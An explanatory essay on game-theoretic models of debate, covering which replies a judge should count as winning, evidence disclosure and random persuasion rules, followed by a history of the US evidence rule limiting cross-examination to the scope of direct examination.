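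Most people who judged equally good evidence therefore did not draw the model's recommended inference. Rubinstein accepts that this result could count as evidence against his view, and he invites readers to ask whether he would have reported surveys that failed. No independent group appears to have repeated these surveys or tested what judges infer when a debater answers with a distant argument.

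### The judge's beliefs under the optimal table

A judge who uses the optimal table would be right to draw the inference, whatever people do in practice. To work out what she should believe, Glazer and Rubinstein assume that speaker 1 opens with the lowest-numbered aspect that speaker 2 cannot defeat. If he has no such aspect, he cites the lowest-numbered one in his favour. Speaker 2 gives his lowest-numbered winning reply or, if he has none, cites the lowest-numbered aspect in his favour. The judge knows that they argue this way.

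If speaker 1 opens with aspect 1 and speaker 2 replies with aspect 3, the judge concludes that aspect 2 favours speaker 1, since speaker 2 could otherwise have won by replying with it. Speaker 1 now has two aspects and speaker 2 has one. Aspects 4 and 5 could go either way, and speaker 1 has a majority unless both are against him, so he is right with probability 0.75.

If speaker 2 replies with aspect 2, the judge can also infer that speaker 1 had no better opening, since he chose one that aspect 2 could defeat. If aspects 3 and 4 both favoured speaker 1, he would have won by opening with aspect 3. If aspects 4 and 5 both favoured him, he would have won by opening with aspect 5, because aspect 1 also favours him. This excludes three of the eight combinations of aspects 3, 4 and 5. Speaker 1 has a majority in only one of the remaining five, the state (1, 2, 1, 2, 1), so he is right with probability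 0.2.

| Reply to aspect 1 | What the judge concludes | Probability that speaker 1 is right | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Speaker 1 had no winning opening | 0.2 | Speaker 2 |
| 3 | Aspect 2 favours speaker 1 | 0.75 | Speaker 1 |
| 4 | Aspects 2 and 3 favour speaker 1 | 1 | Speaker 1 |
| 5 | Aspects 2, 3 and 4 favour speaker 1 | 1 | Speaker 1 |

In each of these cases, and for the other openings, the ruling in the table favors the speaker who is more likely to be right. The judge is least confident in her ruling when speaker 1 opens with aspect 3 and speaker 2 replies with aspect 1, and even then speaker 1 is right in two of the three possible states.

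The model began by assuming that the judge follows the persuasion rule. If she could do better by breaking it after the speeches, she would be tempted to do so, and speakers who expected that would argue differently. With the optimal table, she has no such temptation. Glazer and Rubinstein add the judge to the game as a third player and state that the table and the two speakers' strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by departing from it alone. To complete the argument, they also have to specify what the judge would believe after exchanges that never happen in equilibrium, such as aspect 3 followed by aspect 5.

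The figure of 0.75 depends on which aspect a losing speaker cites. He gains nothing by citing his lowest-numbered one, because he loses whatever he says. If he instead chose at random among the aspects in his favour, speaker 1 would be right with probability 6/7 after aspect 1 was answered with aspect 3, and the ruling would be the same.

The economist Barton Lipman describes the general idea behind these calculations in *Comments on Rubinstein's Economics and Language* (1999). He says that if speakers make a statement only in certain situations, it means that one of those situations holds, in addition to any evidence it contains. So "aspect 3 favours me" means that the true state is one of four when it is a reply to aspect 1, but it would mean something else as an opening claim.

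### Citing aspects in order

The three-player game has other equilibria, including one that Glazer and Rubinstein consider particularly natural. Speaker 1 cites the lowest-numbered aspect that favours him. Speaker 2 cites the next aspect after it that favours him or, if there is none, the lowest-numbered one that does. The judge treats every aspect that a speaker skipped as favouring the other side. She then counts the aspects on each side and rules for speaker 1 if he has at least as many as speaker 2.

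For example, if speaker 1 opens with aspect 2 and speaker 2 replies with aspect 5, the judge concludes that aspect 1 favours speaker 2 and that aspects 3 and 4 favour speaker 1, so speaker 1 wins three aspects to two.

This convention is easy to remember, but it leads to seven mistakes. Five occur because no reply can defeat aspect 1. If speaker 1 opens with it, he has skipped no aspects, so speaker 2 can claim only the one he cites. The count is at worst one each, and speaker 1 wins ties. He therefore wins undeservedly in the five states where he has aspect 1 and at most one other. The other two mistakes are (2, 1, 1, 2, 2), where speaker 1 wins with two aspects, and (2, 1, 2, 1, 1), where he loses with three.

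In this equilibrium too, the judge correctly believes that every skipped aspect favours the other side. She makes more mistakes because the speakers' choices leave her with less useful information. If one speaker opens with aspect 1 and the other replies with aspect 2, she knows nothing about the other three aspects, and each speaker is equally likely to be right.

The survey answers fit this convention at least as well as they fit the optimal table. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that answering Tuesday with Thursday concedes Wednesday, and that criticising the fourth musician concedes the two between him and the first, which are both inferences about skipped items in a sequence. Even if the surveys accurately reflect how people interpret replies, they don't show that people use a convention that minimises mistakes.

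### A single speaker who chooses his evidence

A speaker can make an admission even without an opponent. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) study somebody who can prove some of his private information but not all of it. They show that limiting his choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative.

Glazer and Rubinstein consider this paper the closest to their own in spirit and describe one version of its model. The truth is either high or low, with equal probability. The speaker sees several signals, each of which matches the truth with the same probability, above one half. He always wants the listener to believe the truth is high, and can show her one signal, which he cannot fake. Her best policy is to put the signals in a fixed order and treat any signal he shows as an admission that all the earlier ones were low.

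Suppose a manufacturer has three test results for a product, and each test is right 70% of the time. If he may choose which result to show, he can show a favourable one unless all three are unfavourable. A buyer who sees a favourable result should then think there is only about a 60% chance that the product is good.

Now suppose she reads the tests in order. If the manufacturer shows test 1, she believes the product is good with probability 70%. If he shows test 2, he admits that test 1 was bad, the two results cancel out, and she is back at 50%. If he shows test 3, he admits two bad results, and she ends up at 30%. He will show the earliest good result he has because it makes the best impression. Her average probability for the wrong answer falls from about 42% to 38%, although she still sees only one test.

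As in the debate, equally reliable pieces of evidence have different effects because of what the speaker could have shown instead.

### When the inference fails

The judge's inference about house 2 holds only if the buyer knew that house 2 would win. A buyer who has never seen the table might know that houses 2 and 4 are both defective and mention house 4 because its roof looks worse. The judge would then wrongly credit the builder with a sound house.

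Errors like this destroy the table's advantage. Suppose the buyer names one of his defective houses at random, while the builder argues as before and the judge follows the table. She then makes 10.5 mistakes on average instead of three, and all the additional ones go against the buyer. She would make only four if she ignored him, heard two surveyors from the builder, and used the best rule for one speaker. A judge who wants to use the table therefore has to explain it to both sides before they choose their evidence.

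The inference also fails if the buyer doesn't know the condition of house 2, or knows it but cannot prove it. Suppose there is an even chance that he has the report on house 2, whatever it says. If he doesn't cite house 2, the probability that it is sound is only two thirds, leaving aside what the builder's choice of opening reveals, because he would also have to pass over a defective house if he had no report. The judge therefore needs to know what evidence he holds to tell how much his omission reveals.

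The Tel Aviv scenarios differ in who knows what evidence is available. Both debaters have all five television reports, and all three friends watched the band. In the original question about cities, the student knows which reports he has, but nothing suggests that the audience does. An audience that hears about Brussels might reasonably assume that he never looked into Manila.

Listeners also have to understand the convention. In a later paper on firms and their customers, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) find that firms may not disclose information voluntarily if too few customers would understand it. In a debate, a buyer who passes over a striking defect in house 4 to prove a small one in house 2 gains nothing if the judge doesn't know why he chose house 2.

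Lipman points out a difficulty with any convention of this kind. If a sentence gets its meaning only from the situations in which people use it, nothing connects that meaning to the words. "I live in Wisconsin and it is cold" could mean that Lipman is hungry or that Rubinstein lives in Israel, provided everybody used it that way. He suggests that real languages avoid this partly because people have limited memories, and a meaning built from familiar parts is easier to remember. The optimal table lacks this advantage, since someone who forgot it could not work out from the houses themselves why house 5 defeats house 2 but house 4 does not.

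## Which replies count as related

Students who answered Bangkok with Manila seemed to want a reply that was close to the argument it answered. The optimal table has no such pattern. Glazer and Rubinstein say that nobody sees rules like this in practice because people state real rules of debate in ordinary language, using relations they already associate with the subject, such as whether a city is in the Far East or whether one weekday follows another. In their later note, they calculate how well a judge can do if her rule may use only such relations.

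### Brick houses and timber houses

The first example divides five people into three men and two women, and houses work the same way. Suppose houses 1, 2 and 3 are brick, houses 4 and 5 are timber, and people can refer to a house only by its material. A persuasion rule then only has to specify which materials defeat a brick opening and which defeat a timber opening. Each has four possibilities, so there are 16 rules.

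One natural rule requires the buyer to answer with a defective house of the same material. A brick opening then succeeds only if all three brick houses are sound, and a timber opening only if both timber houses are sound. The builder wins undeservedly in (2, 2, 2, 1, 1), where only the two timber houses are sound. He loses undeservedly whenever exactly two brick houses and one timber house are sound, because one house of each material is defective, so the buyer can answer either opening. There are six such states, since there are three ways to choose the two sound brick houses and two ways to choose the sound timber house. This gives seven mistakes in total.

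Now suppose the buyer must answer with a house of the other material. A brick opening succeeds only if both timber houses are sound, and a timber opening succeeds only if all three brick houses are sound. Whenever the builder wins, he has at least three sound houses, so he never wins undeservedly. He still loses in the six states with two sound brick houses and one sound timber house. He also loses in (1, 1, 1, 2, 2), because the buyer can answer any brick house with a defective timber one. The total is again seven. (The note gives the right total but describes only the first six of these states.)

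The two rules give the same ruling in 30 of the 32 states, even though they sound like opposites. They differ only when every house of one material is sound and every house of the other is defective. Each of the other 14 rules makes at least nine mistakes. The same-category rule only ties for best, although Glazer and Rubinstein called it the best one available in these terms in their 2001 paper.

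The tie does not depend on the split between three and two. Suppose only house 1 is brick. Under the same-material rule, the buyer can never answer a brick opening, because the builder has just shown that the only brick house is sound. The builder wins if house 1 is sound or all four timber houses are. He gets five undeserved victories, when house 1 is sound along with at most one other, and four undeserved defeats, when house 1 and one timber house are defective. Under the other-material rule, he wins if house 1 and at least one timber house are sound. He then gets four undeserved victories and five undeserved defeats. Both rules make nine mistakes, and no rule in these terms makes fewer. (Glazer and Rubinstein list as equally good a rule under which speaker 1 wins if and only if he cites the single aspect, but that rule makes ten, because he also wins when nothing else favours him.)

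### Partners, neighbours and rankings

The note's next example has two married couples and a single person. The equivalent with houses could be two semi-detached pairs, {1, 2} and {4, 5}, with a detached house, 3, between them. The speakers can say whether a house is detached, and the buyer can also say whether his house is attached to the builder's or belongs to the other pair.

If the buyer must show that the attached house is defective, the builder wins whenever both houses in a pair are sound. He wins undeservedly in the two states where only the houses in one pair are sound, and loses undeservedly in the four states where the detached house and one house from each pair are sound. If the buyer must instead answer with a house from the other pair, the builder needs a sound pair and at least one sound house in the other pair. He never wins undeservedly under this rule, but he loses undeservedly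 in the six states where the detached house and exactly two others are sound, so each rule gives the wrong result in six states.

Glazer and Rubinstein state that the minimum number of mistakes in these terms is six, but a mixed rule makes only five. Under this rule, an opening with the detached house always succeeds, and a defect in the other pair defeats an opening with a semi-detached house. If the detached house is defective and three of the others are sound, both houses in one pair are sound, so the builder can win by opening with the sound house in the other pair. He therefore never loses undeservedly. He wins undeservedly only when the detached house is sound along with at most one other house, which gives five states.

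In the examples so far, a judge would make as many mistakes by requiring replies to be similar to the opening claim as by requiring them to be dissimilar. Under either rule, she would make far fewer than the 15 she would make if every reply won, or if none did. Both rules help her because only some replies win and both speakers know which ones before they choose.

Nearness seems to matter more when the houses stand in a row. If the buyer must answer with a next-door neighbour, the judge makes five mistakes. The builder wins when he should lose if only houses 1 and 2 or only houses 4 and 5 are sound, because he can open with the end house, whose one neighbour is sound. He loses when he should win if the sound houses are 1, 3 and 5; 1, 3 and 4; or 2, 3 and 5, because every sound house then has a defective neighbour. If the buyer must answer with a house that is not next door, the judge makes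 seven mistakes, all against the builder.

The difference comes from the ends of the row. An end house has one neighbour but three non-neighbours, so the second rule turns an opening with house 1 into a claim about four houses. That claim is too long to help in any narrow majority. If the houses form a ring instead, every house has two neighbours and two non-neighbours, and both rules make five mistakes.

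A ranking works worst. Suppose everybody knows the order of the houses by price, and the buyer must answer with a defective house that costs more than the builder's. If the most expensive house is sound, the builder wins by opening with it, because the buyer has no possible answer. If it is defective, the buyer can use it to defeat every other opening. The outcome depends only on the most expensive house, and the judge makes ten mistakes. A rule that requires a cheaper house gives the same result, except that the outcome depends on the cheapest house.

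### Why mutual relations fall short

Being made of the same material, being attached and being neighbours are all mutual relations, and so are their opposites. For example, if house 2 is next to house 1, then house 1 is next to house 2. But the winning replies in the optimal table are mostly one-way, since only aspects 4 and 5 defeat each other.

No rule based on a mutual relation can make as few as three mistakes. Every optimal table has seven or eight winning replies (see the section on errors). A mutual relation adds winning replies two at a time, so the table would need eight, from four related pairs of houses. Two houses would have one related house each, and the other three would have two each. The only arrangements that fit are a row, which gives five mistakes, and a group of three with a separate group of two, which gives seven. The same check shows that no other mutual relation makes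 fewer than five.

A judge who hears only the builder can make fewer mistakes than one who uses the same-material reply rule. With three brick and two timber houses, Glazer and Rubinstein's best one-speaker rule requires the builder to present two sound houses of the same material. It leads to four mistakes, compared with seven under the reply rule. Under the reply rule, a brick opening succeeds only if all three brick houses are sound. The one-speaker rule requires only two of the three, which removes the six undeserved defeats but adds three undeserved victories.

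The table below compares the number of mistakes under each set of terms. The last column gives the fewest mistakes the judge can make when hearing two arguments from the builder alone.

| Terms available | Reply must be of this kind | Reply must be of the opposite kind | Builder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three brick houses, two timber | Same material: 7 | Other material: 7 | 4 |
| One brick house, four timber | Same material: 9 | Other material: 9 | 6 |
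| Two attached pairs, one detached house | Attached house: 6 | Other pair: 6 | 6 |
| Neighbours in a row | Next door: 5 | Not next door: 7 | 5 |
| Ranking by price | More expensive: 10 | Cheaper: 10 | 10 |

Hearing the buyer doesn't reduce the number of mistakes in any of these rows, although the mixed rule for attached pairs makes one fewer mistake than the builder-alone rule. The second speaker helps reach the optimum of three mistakes only when the rule can refer to individual houses.

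The size of the categories also matters when there are more aspects. Chevaleyre and Maudet tested rules for one speaker with 21 aspects, in which the speaker had to cite three favourable aspects from a single group. With three groups, the best rule they found gave the wrong answer in 47% of states, because a speaker could nearly always find three favourable aspects in a large group. The error was 36% with five groups, 26% with six, and 21% with seven groups of three. Grouping helped even though the groups were randomly generated, but the experiments were limited, and Chevaleyre and Maudet say they need more evidence before drawing a firm conclusion.

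### Criteria that have nothing to do with the merits

If categories help only by restricting which arguments win, a criterion irrelevant to the dispute should help too. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, a politician can check only four of one economist's 32 cases and four of the other's 8. They suggest she could announce that she will be more impressed by cases from countries with seven-letter names.

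Suppose that 10 of the 40 cases come from countries such as Germany and Denmark, and that chance determines which side each case supports. An economist who can present four of these cases beats one who cannot, and the politician tosses a coin if both can. The economist with 32 cases almost always has at least four that qualify. The economist with 8 has at least four only about 9% of the time. The politician picks the wrong economist in about 4.5% of debates, compared with 50% if she had just asked each for four good cases.

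A criterion like this is safe only if it really is irrelevant. If most of the seven-letter countries were rich, and minimum wages had different effects in rich countries, the rule would favour one answer regardless of the full record. Heckett and Conitzer's random marks on sets of four cases avoid this problem because they are unrelated to what the cases are about.

On average, the stronger economist has about 162 marked sets among his 35,960, and the weaker has about 0.3 among his 70. In about 73% of cases, the weaker economist has no marked set and loses, because a marked set beats an unmarked one.

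If the weaker economist has a marked set, the outcome depends on the politician's randomly filled table. Suppose the weaker economist has two marked sets. Each of the stronger economist's marked sets beats both with probability one quarter. The stronger economist has about 162 marked sets, so almost certainly at least one beats both, and he can present it and win whatever his opponent does. He is in danger of losing only if the weaker economist has many marked sets, perhaps five or more, which is very rare.

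From this, Heckett and Conitzer derive an error of at most 0.000035, or 1 in about 28,000. The actual error is much smaller, since calculating the same probabilities directly gives an average below one in a million. This average is taken over all possible marks and tables, so at least one combination of marks and table must do at least that well. The argument proves that a good rule exists without identifying one, but nearly any random draw would work, because the average could not be so small if many draws had large errors.

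### When each side knows only its own evidence

The stronger economist could choose a winning set because he knew which marked sets his opponent held. Economists who have studied the same historical record may well know this, but parties to a dispute often do not know what the other side can prove.

Under the random ranking, in which the higher-ranked set wins, the economists do not need this knowledge, because each does best by presenting his own highest-ranked set whatever he believes about his opponent. The weaker economist wins only if the highest-ranked of all the available sets is one of his 70. The chance of that is 70 in 36,030, or about 0.19%, more than fifty times the earlier bound.

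The gap grows with the imbalance. When both sides know all the evidence, the best possible error falls faster than any inverse power of the ratio between the numbers of available arguments. Under the random ranking, making that ratio ten times larger makes the error only about ten times smaller.

No rule could remove this difference in general. Heckett and Conitzer describe a debate in which the side that should win has all *m* arguments and the other side has a random *n* of them. The weaker side can choose an argument as though it had all *m*, and present that argument if it has it. This happens with probability *n*/*m*, and the stronger side then cannot distinguish its opponent from an equal. An equal opponent wins half the time, averaged over the two speaking positions, so the error is at least *n*/(2*m*) under any rule. If the stronger side had 100 arguments and the weaker had 10, the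 judge would be wrong at least 5% of the time.

Giving the correct side more evidence can make the judge's task harder. Suppose three arguments defeat one another as in rock, paper, scissors, and the incorrect side holds one of them at random. If the correct side holds only the argument that defeats it, it can work out what its opponent holds, and the judge can be right every time. If the correct side holds all three but doesn't know which one its opponent has, it has to guess, and no rule can bring the error below one sixth.

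### Why a perfect rule is hard to find

For the five-aspect debate, a computer can find the best table by checking every possible one. Each of the four possible replies to each of the five openings either wins or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰ tables, about a million. With seven aspects and one argument each, there are 2⁴², more than four trillion.

Heckett and Conitzer prove that any method for deciding whether a perfect rule exists would also solve satisfiability, the well-known hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. For example, a party host might require that Anna or Ben comes, and that Anna stays away or Carl comes. Two conditions like these are easy to meet, but no known method is fast for every long list. The difficulty of deciding whether a perfect rule exists is therefore not just a matter of having too many tables to try.

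They turn such a list into a debate as follows:

- For each guest, there is a situation in which speaker 1 should win. He can argue either that the guest comes or that the guest stays away. Speaker 2 can cite that guest in connection with any condition.
- For each condition, there is a situation in which speaker 2 should win. He can cite any guest the condition mentions. For each of those guests, speaker 1 can make the argument that goes against the condition. For the condition that Anna or Ben comes, he can argue that Anna stays away or that Ben stays away.

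A perfect rule must give speaker 1 a safe argument about each guest, one that wins whatever speaker 2 says. If the safe argument about Anna is that she stays away, the rule in effect puts her on the list of absent guests. Suppose it does the same with Ben. In the situation for the first condition, speaker 2 could cite Anna or Ben, but speaker 1 would have a winning answer to each. Speaker 2 has a safe argument in that situation only if at least one of them comes.

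A perfect rule therefore exists if and only if some guest list meets every condition. (The full proof also deals with speakers who say nothing.) Checking a proposed rule is easy, so the problem is NP-complete rather than harder. The result applies only to finding a perfect rule in the worst case. A judge who can accept a small error may find a good rule quickly by drawing one at random, as in the example of the economists.

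### Arbitrary rules, fairness and memory

A losing party may object that a rule like this is unfair. The buyer has proved that house 4 is defective, but he loses because the judge's table contains a 2 where he needed a 4. The only reason the judge can give him is that a table of this kind leads to few mistakes overall, which is not specific to his houses.

The judge can at least ensure that no particular combination of sound houses always leads to the wrong verdict, by numbering the houses at random before the debate and telling both speakers the result. A builder with exactly three sound houses then has a 10% chance of losing undeservedly, whichever three they are. A buyer with exactly three defective houses has a 20% chance, since two of the table's three mistakes favour the speaker who opens. If the judge also tosses a coin to decide who opens, both chances become 15%. A party with four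 or five houses in his favour never loses.

Renumbering the houses doesn't protect a builder when the rule uses a familiar category such as material. Under the same-material rule, a builder with two sound brick houses and one sound timber house loses every time, because the materials stay the same. All the undeserved defeats fall on builders whose sound houses are of mixed materials, even though the rule looks more reasonable than a random numbering.

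Random marks are also fair in that both economists have the same chance of getting useful marks for each set they can make. The economist with more evidence can make more sets, so he is more likely to benefit, which is what the politician wants. She must stick to the rule afterwards, though, and Heckett and Conitzer assume throughout that she can.

The objection about memory is stronger. Lipman points out that someone who knows the prefix "post" and the word that follows it can usually work out what the whole means without learning it separately. Similarly, anyone who remembers a rule such as "answer with the house next door" can apply it to a row of any length, whereas someone who has memorised the optimal table for five houses has no guidance for a row of six.

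This matters most for unwritten conventions. Glazer and Rubinstein treat the rules for interpreting a debate as already in the listener's mind, and people are unlikely to memorize an arbitrary table for arguments with friends. In a formal debate, the judge can hand both speakers a card with five lines. If she prefers a rule they can remember, she can require each reply to be a next-door neighbour of the opening claim, but she will make two more mistakes across the 32 states.

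The politician's table would be too large to fit on a card. With 200 historical periods that might supply a case, there are about 65 million possible sets of four, and the full table has a row and a column for each set. Heckett and Conitzer suggest looking for shorter descriptions of such rules, but they note that speakers could then have to work out their best argument from the compressed version. Having a winning set doesn't help an economist who cannot find it in time. The seven-letter rule leads to more mistakes, but both economists can see at once which of their cases qualify.

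## The scope-of-direct-examination rule in evidence law

The rule that keeps cross-examination within the scope of direct examination is much easier to remember than a table of winning replies.

At trial, the plaintiff or prosecutor presents witnesses first. After each witness's direct and cross-examination, the lawyer who called her can question her again on *redirect examination*, usually to explain or repair what came out on cross. After the plaintiff's last witness, the defendant calls his own. The plaintiff may then answer the defendant's evidence in *rebuttal*. A casebook published by Carolina Academic Press also lists the defendant's surrebuttal before the closing arguments.

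If there is a jury, it decides the facts, while the presiding judge decides which questions a witness has to answer. In this section "the court" means the presiding judge, because "judge" has so far meant the person who decides between the two speakers.

### The text of Rule 611(b)

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 611(b), cross-examination "should not go beyond the subject matter of the direct examination", except for questions about whether the witness is believable. This wording is from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), which includes amendments up to December 2024.

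The exception for credibility is necessary because lawyers rarely ask their own witnesses about reasons to doubt them.

The court can also let a lawyer raise a new subject on cross-examination, but he must then question the witness "as if on direct examination." This means he normally can't ask leading questions, which suggest their own answer ("The roof leaked, didn't it?"), though he normally can during the rest of cross-examination. He has to ask something like "What condition was the roof in?" instead. He may still lead if the witness is hostile to him or is tied to the other side.

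Congress enacted the rule in 1975, and the rulemakers reworded it in 1987 and 2011 without intending to change its effect. A U.S. Supreme Court order (2026) amends only Rule 801, on hearsay, starting in December 2026. That change is relevant to cross-examination because the jury will be able to treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof of what it asserts, even if she did not make it under oath at an earlier proceeding.

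Further amendments to the evidence rules are planned, but none to the scope-of-direct rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Judge Jesse Furman, 2026) describes proposals on Rules 104, 609 and 902, and a draft rule on evidence produced by AI. One concern behind the AI draft is that an opponent cannot cross-examine a program.

### A witness who proves only a signature

Suppose Ruth sues Daniel on a written promise to repay $10,000. She calls a clerk who was in the room when Daniel signed it. Her lawyer asks the clerk only whether he saw Daniel sign and whether the signature on the paper is the one he saw. The clerk says yes to both. He also knows that Daniel repaid the money in cash six months later.

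Daniel's lawyer may ask how far away the clerk was standing, because that concerns the signing. He may ask whether the clerk works for Ruth, because that concerns credibility. A question about the repayment goes beyond the direct examination, since it concerns a different event on a different day.

If Ruth's lawyer objects, the court can allow the question or exclude it. If the court excludes it, Daniel can call the clerk as his own witness when his turn comes. The jury then hears about the repayment anyway, perhaps two days later.

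It is harder to decide whether Daniel's lawyer may ask on cross-examination if Ruth told Daniel that the paper was only a receipt. Ruth's lawyer will say that the direct examination covered only the signing. Daniel's lawyer will say that anyone who testifies that a man signed a promise implies that the man knew what he was signing. They disagree about how broadly to describe the subject of the direct examination. It could be the signature, the meeting at which Daniel signed, or the whole loan, and the text of the rule doesn't settle which.

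Federal courts usually describe the subject matter of direct examination broadly. According to vLex's *Scope of Cross-Examination*, a chapter from an evidence treatise, it includes "all inferences and implications" of the testimony. The chapter quotes *Macaulay v. Anas*, a 2003 appeals decision. The court required only that cross-examination be "reasonably related" to direct, and accepted that matching the two takes a series of judgement calls. Daniel's lawyer could probably ask about the receipt under that approach.

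Older courts could be stricter. In *The Erie and Pacific Dispatch v. Edward N. Stanley et al*, an 1887 Illinois case, the owners of goods sued a carrier over delay and damage. An agent of the carrier testified only about when and where he had received the goods. The carrier's lawyer wanted to ask him about earlier dealings, to show that the owners' agent knew of limits on the carrier's liability. The court held that these questions were not proper cross-examination, although the dealings might have decided how much the carrier owed.

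vLex's *Seymour v. Malcolm McDonald* concerned a draft, which is a written order to pay money. The defendant's lawyer tried to show on cross-examination that somebody had used fraud to make Seymour accept the draft. The appeals court approved the exclusion of this evidence and said that the defendant should have called the witness himself. Before such a court, Daniel might have to wait before asking about the receipt.

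Under Rule 611(b), the court has to decide what both the question and the earlier testimony are about, because questions in court are not labeled as the numbered houses are. Each side has a reason to describe those subjects differently.

### The rule before 1975

American courts disagreed about the scope of cross-examination for much of the nineteenth century. In *Legg v. Drake* (CounselStack), an 1853 Ohio decision, the court described English authority for a right so broad that a lawyer could cross-examine a witness whom the other side had called and sworn in but never questioned. The court said that American practice differed on that point, and it found no full agreement on whether cross-examination had to keep to the subjects raised on direct examination.

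One argument for the broad right of cross-examination depended on an old principle that a party who calls a witness cannot attack her honesty. The worry in *Sawrey v. Murrell*, a North Carolina case of 1806 (case.law), was that a defendant limited to the plaintiff's subjects would have to call the witness himself to ask about anything else. He might then leave useful facts undiscovered, because he would lose the right to discredit her if he called her.

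Pennsylvania's judges saw no need for the English practice. In *Floyd v. Bovard* (1843; CounselStack), the court accepted that one witness might know some facts that helped the plaintiff and others that helped the defendant. It said each side could call him in turn, and the other could then cross-examine him. Mississippi's high court took the opposite view in *Mask et al v. The State*, over a dissent, and allowed cross-examination on everything at issue in the case.

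The Supreme Court first stated the restrictive rule in *Philadelphia & Trenton Railroad v. Stimpson* (1840), which Justia reproduces. James Stimpson had patented a way for railway carriages to turn tight corners, and he sued a railroad for infringement. The railroad called Ross Winans as a witness, and he mentioned on cross-examination that he had heard of another company paying Stimpson $5,000. The railroad's lawyers did not object, but they later argued that they should have been able to answer this testimony. Justice Story replied that they could have kept it out, because it was hearsay and unconnected with what Winans had said on direct.

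Story called the rule "now well established, although sometimes lost sight of in our loose practice at trials". His statement became the leading authority for it, even though nobody had relied on the rule to exclude Winans's testimony.

The U.S. Supreme Court used the rule to decide an issue in *Houghton v. Jones* (1863). Mrs Jones claimed land in California and relied on a deed. Her lawyer questioned a man who had signed the deed as a witness, but asked him only about other matters. When the defendant, Houghton, tried to ask the man how the deed had come to be signed, the trial court told Houghton to call him as his own witness. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling and described the rule as long settled, although Houghton's lawyer had pointed out that only some states followed it.

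In *Wills v. Russell* (1879), importers sued to recover a duty on jute. They called a witness to prove that they had paid the duty and protested, and the trial court let the other side ask him on cross-examination whether the jute resembled other taxed fibres. The U.S. Supreme Court praised the rule limiting cross-examination to the subjects of direct examination for promoting "regularity and logical order", but it refused to overturn a verdict just because the trial court had relaxed it. The importers would have had to show serious harm, and they conceded that there was none.

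### The drafters' proposal and Congress's answer

The drafters of the Federal Rules of Evidence first kept the restrictive rule and then dropped it. An advisory committee met 14 times between 1965 and 1968 before circulating a preliminary draft in March 1969 (U.S. Courts, 1970). That draft limited cross-examination to the subjects of the direct examination and the witness's credibility. In October 1971, a senior committee recommended approval of a revised draft, according to another U.S. Courts report.

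The version the Supreme Court eventually sent to Congress contained the *wide-open rule*, which let a lawyer cross-examine a witness on "any matter relevant to any issue in the case, including credibility". The trial judge could limit questions about subjects not raised on direct examination in the interests of justice.

The House Judiciary Committee restored the restrictive rule. In its report, reprinted in govinfo's *Rules of Evidence*, it noted that the federal courts and 39 state jurisdictions already used that rule, and that it helped each side present its case in an orderly way. It also saw less need for broad cross-examination now that parties could learn about each other's evidence before trial. The Senate committee agreed. It acknowledged good arguments for the wide-open rule as a way to bring out all the relevant evidence, but it preferred an orderly and predictable trial and trusted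 the court to make exceptions.

The drafters' proposal would have let Daniel's lawyer ask about the repayment unless the court stopped him, but under the rule Congress enacted, he needs the court's permission if Ruth's lawyer objects. Congress therefore changed which side has to persuade the court. It also required a lawyer who gets permission to ask his questions as if on direct examination.

### Vouching, leading questions and order

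The Advisory Committee's note still appears under Rule 611, although it defends the version that Congress rejected. The Committee considered three justifications for the restrictive rule and found only one persuasive.

The oldest argument for the rule is that a party vouches for a witness, but only on the subjects he asks about. On this view, Ruth vouches for what the clerk says about the signature. If Daniel wants to rely on the clerk's account of the repayment, he should call the clerk himself and vouch for that part. The committee considered the idea of vouching for witnesses discredited. Rule 607 lets any party attack a witness's credibility, including the party that called the witness.

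Rule 607 also weakens the case for the wide-open rule. The North Carolina argument of 1806 was that a party who called a witness lost the right to discredit her. Under Rule 607, Daniel can call the clerk to testify about the repayment and still challenge the clerk's honesty if the clerk denies that it happened.

Another justification for the restrictive rule is that a lawyer who could ask leading questions on any subject might use cross-examination to present his own case, with a friendly witness agreeing to each sentence. The committee answered that courts should control leading questions directly. Rule 611(c) already lets a court forbid them when the witness is really on the cross-examiner's side. Courts need this control even under the restrictive rule, because a court that allows a new subject still has to decide whether the lawyer may lead.

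The remaining justification is orderly presentation. If Daniel's lawyer asks about the repayment while Ruth is still proving that the loan existed, the jury hears part of the defence before the claim is complete. The committee agreed that this reason had merit but objected to turning a question about the order of a trial into a ground for appeal.

Its main authority for the wide-open rule was Charles McCormick's treatise on evidence. McCormick thought that the other arguments were fairly evenly balanced, but that saving time settled the matter. If the rule doesn't limit questions to the scope of direct examination, nobody needs to argue about whether a question falls within it. He complained that the restrictive rule led to "continual bickering" in trial courts, followed by more argument on appeal and frequent reversals. An American Bar Association committee had similarly complained in 1937–38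 that the rule produced technical quibbles that confused juries. It recommended letting lawyers ask about any part of the case that the witness knew about.

McCormick's argument is strong where courts read the rule narrowly and appeals courts enforce it closely. It is weaker where trial courts accept any reasonably related question and appeals courts follow *Wills v. Russell* and look for actual harm. But each remedy gives up some of the order and predictability the Senate committee wanted. A lawyer who plans Ruth's case around the restrictive rule cannot be sure the court will postpone the question about the repayment.

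The restrictive rule can also waste time by making a witness return to answer questions he could have answered when he first testified. In *Wills*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the convenience of the witness, the court or the party who called him as a reason for relaxing the rule.

### Four state versions

States have combined the two rules in different ways. Texas has a simple wide-open rule. Its *Rule 611 Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence* allows cross-examination on "any relevant matter, including credibility".

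Maine also starts from the wide-open rule, but *Rule 611* of the Maine Rules of Evidence (2015) makes an exception for the kind of witness Ruth called. If a witness's direct examination concerns only the signing of a paper, cross-examination must keep to the signing. Federal courts can allow further questions, but this part of Maine's rule gives judges no such discretion and doesn't mention credibility. Maine is therefore stricter than the federal courts about the clerk, although its general rule is broader.

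The likely purpose is to let a party prove a formality without letting the other side ask about everything else the witness knows. Under the old English practice, calling the clerk would have exposed him to questions about the whole loan. Maine also limits cross-examination when a party calls her opponent as a witness. The opponent's own lawyer can then cross-examine him only on what he has just testified about, so the lawyer cannot lead his client through the rest of the defence.

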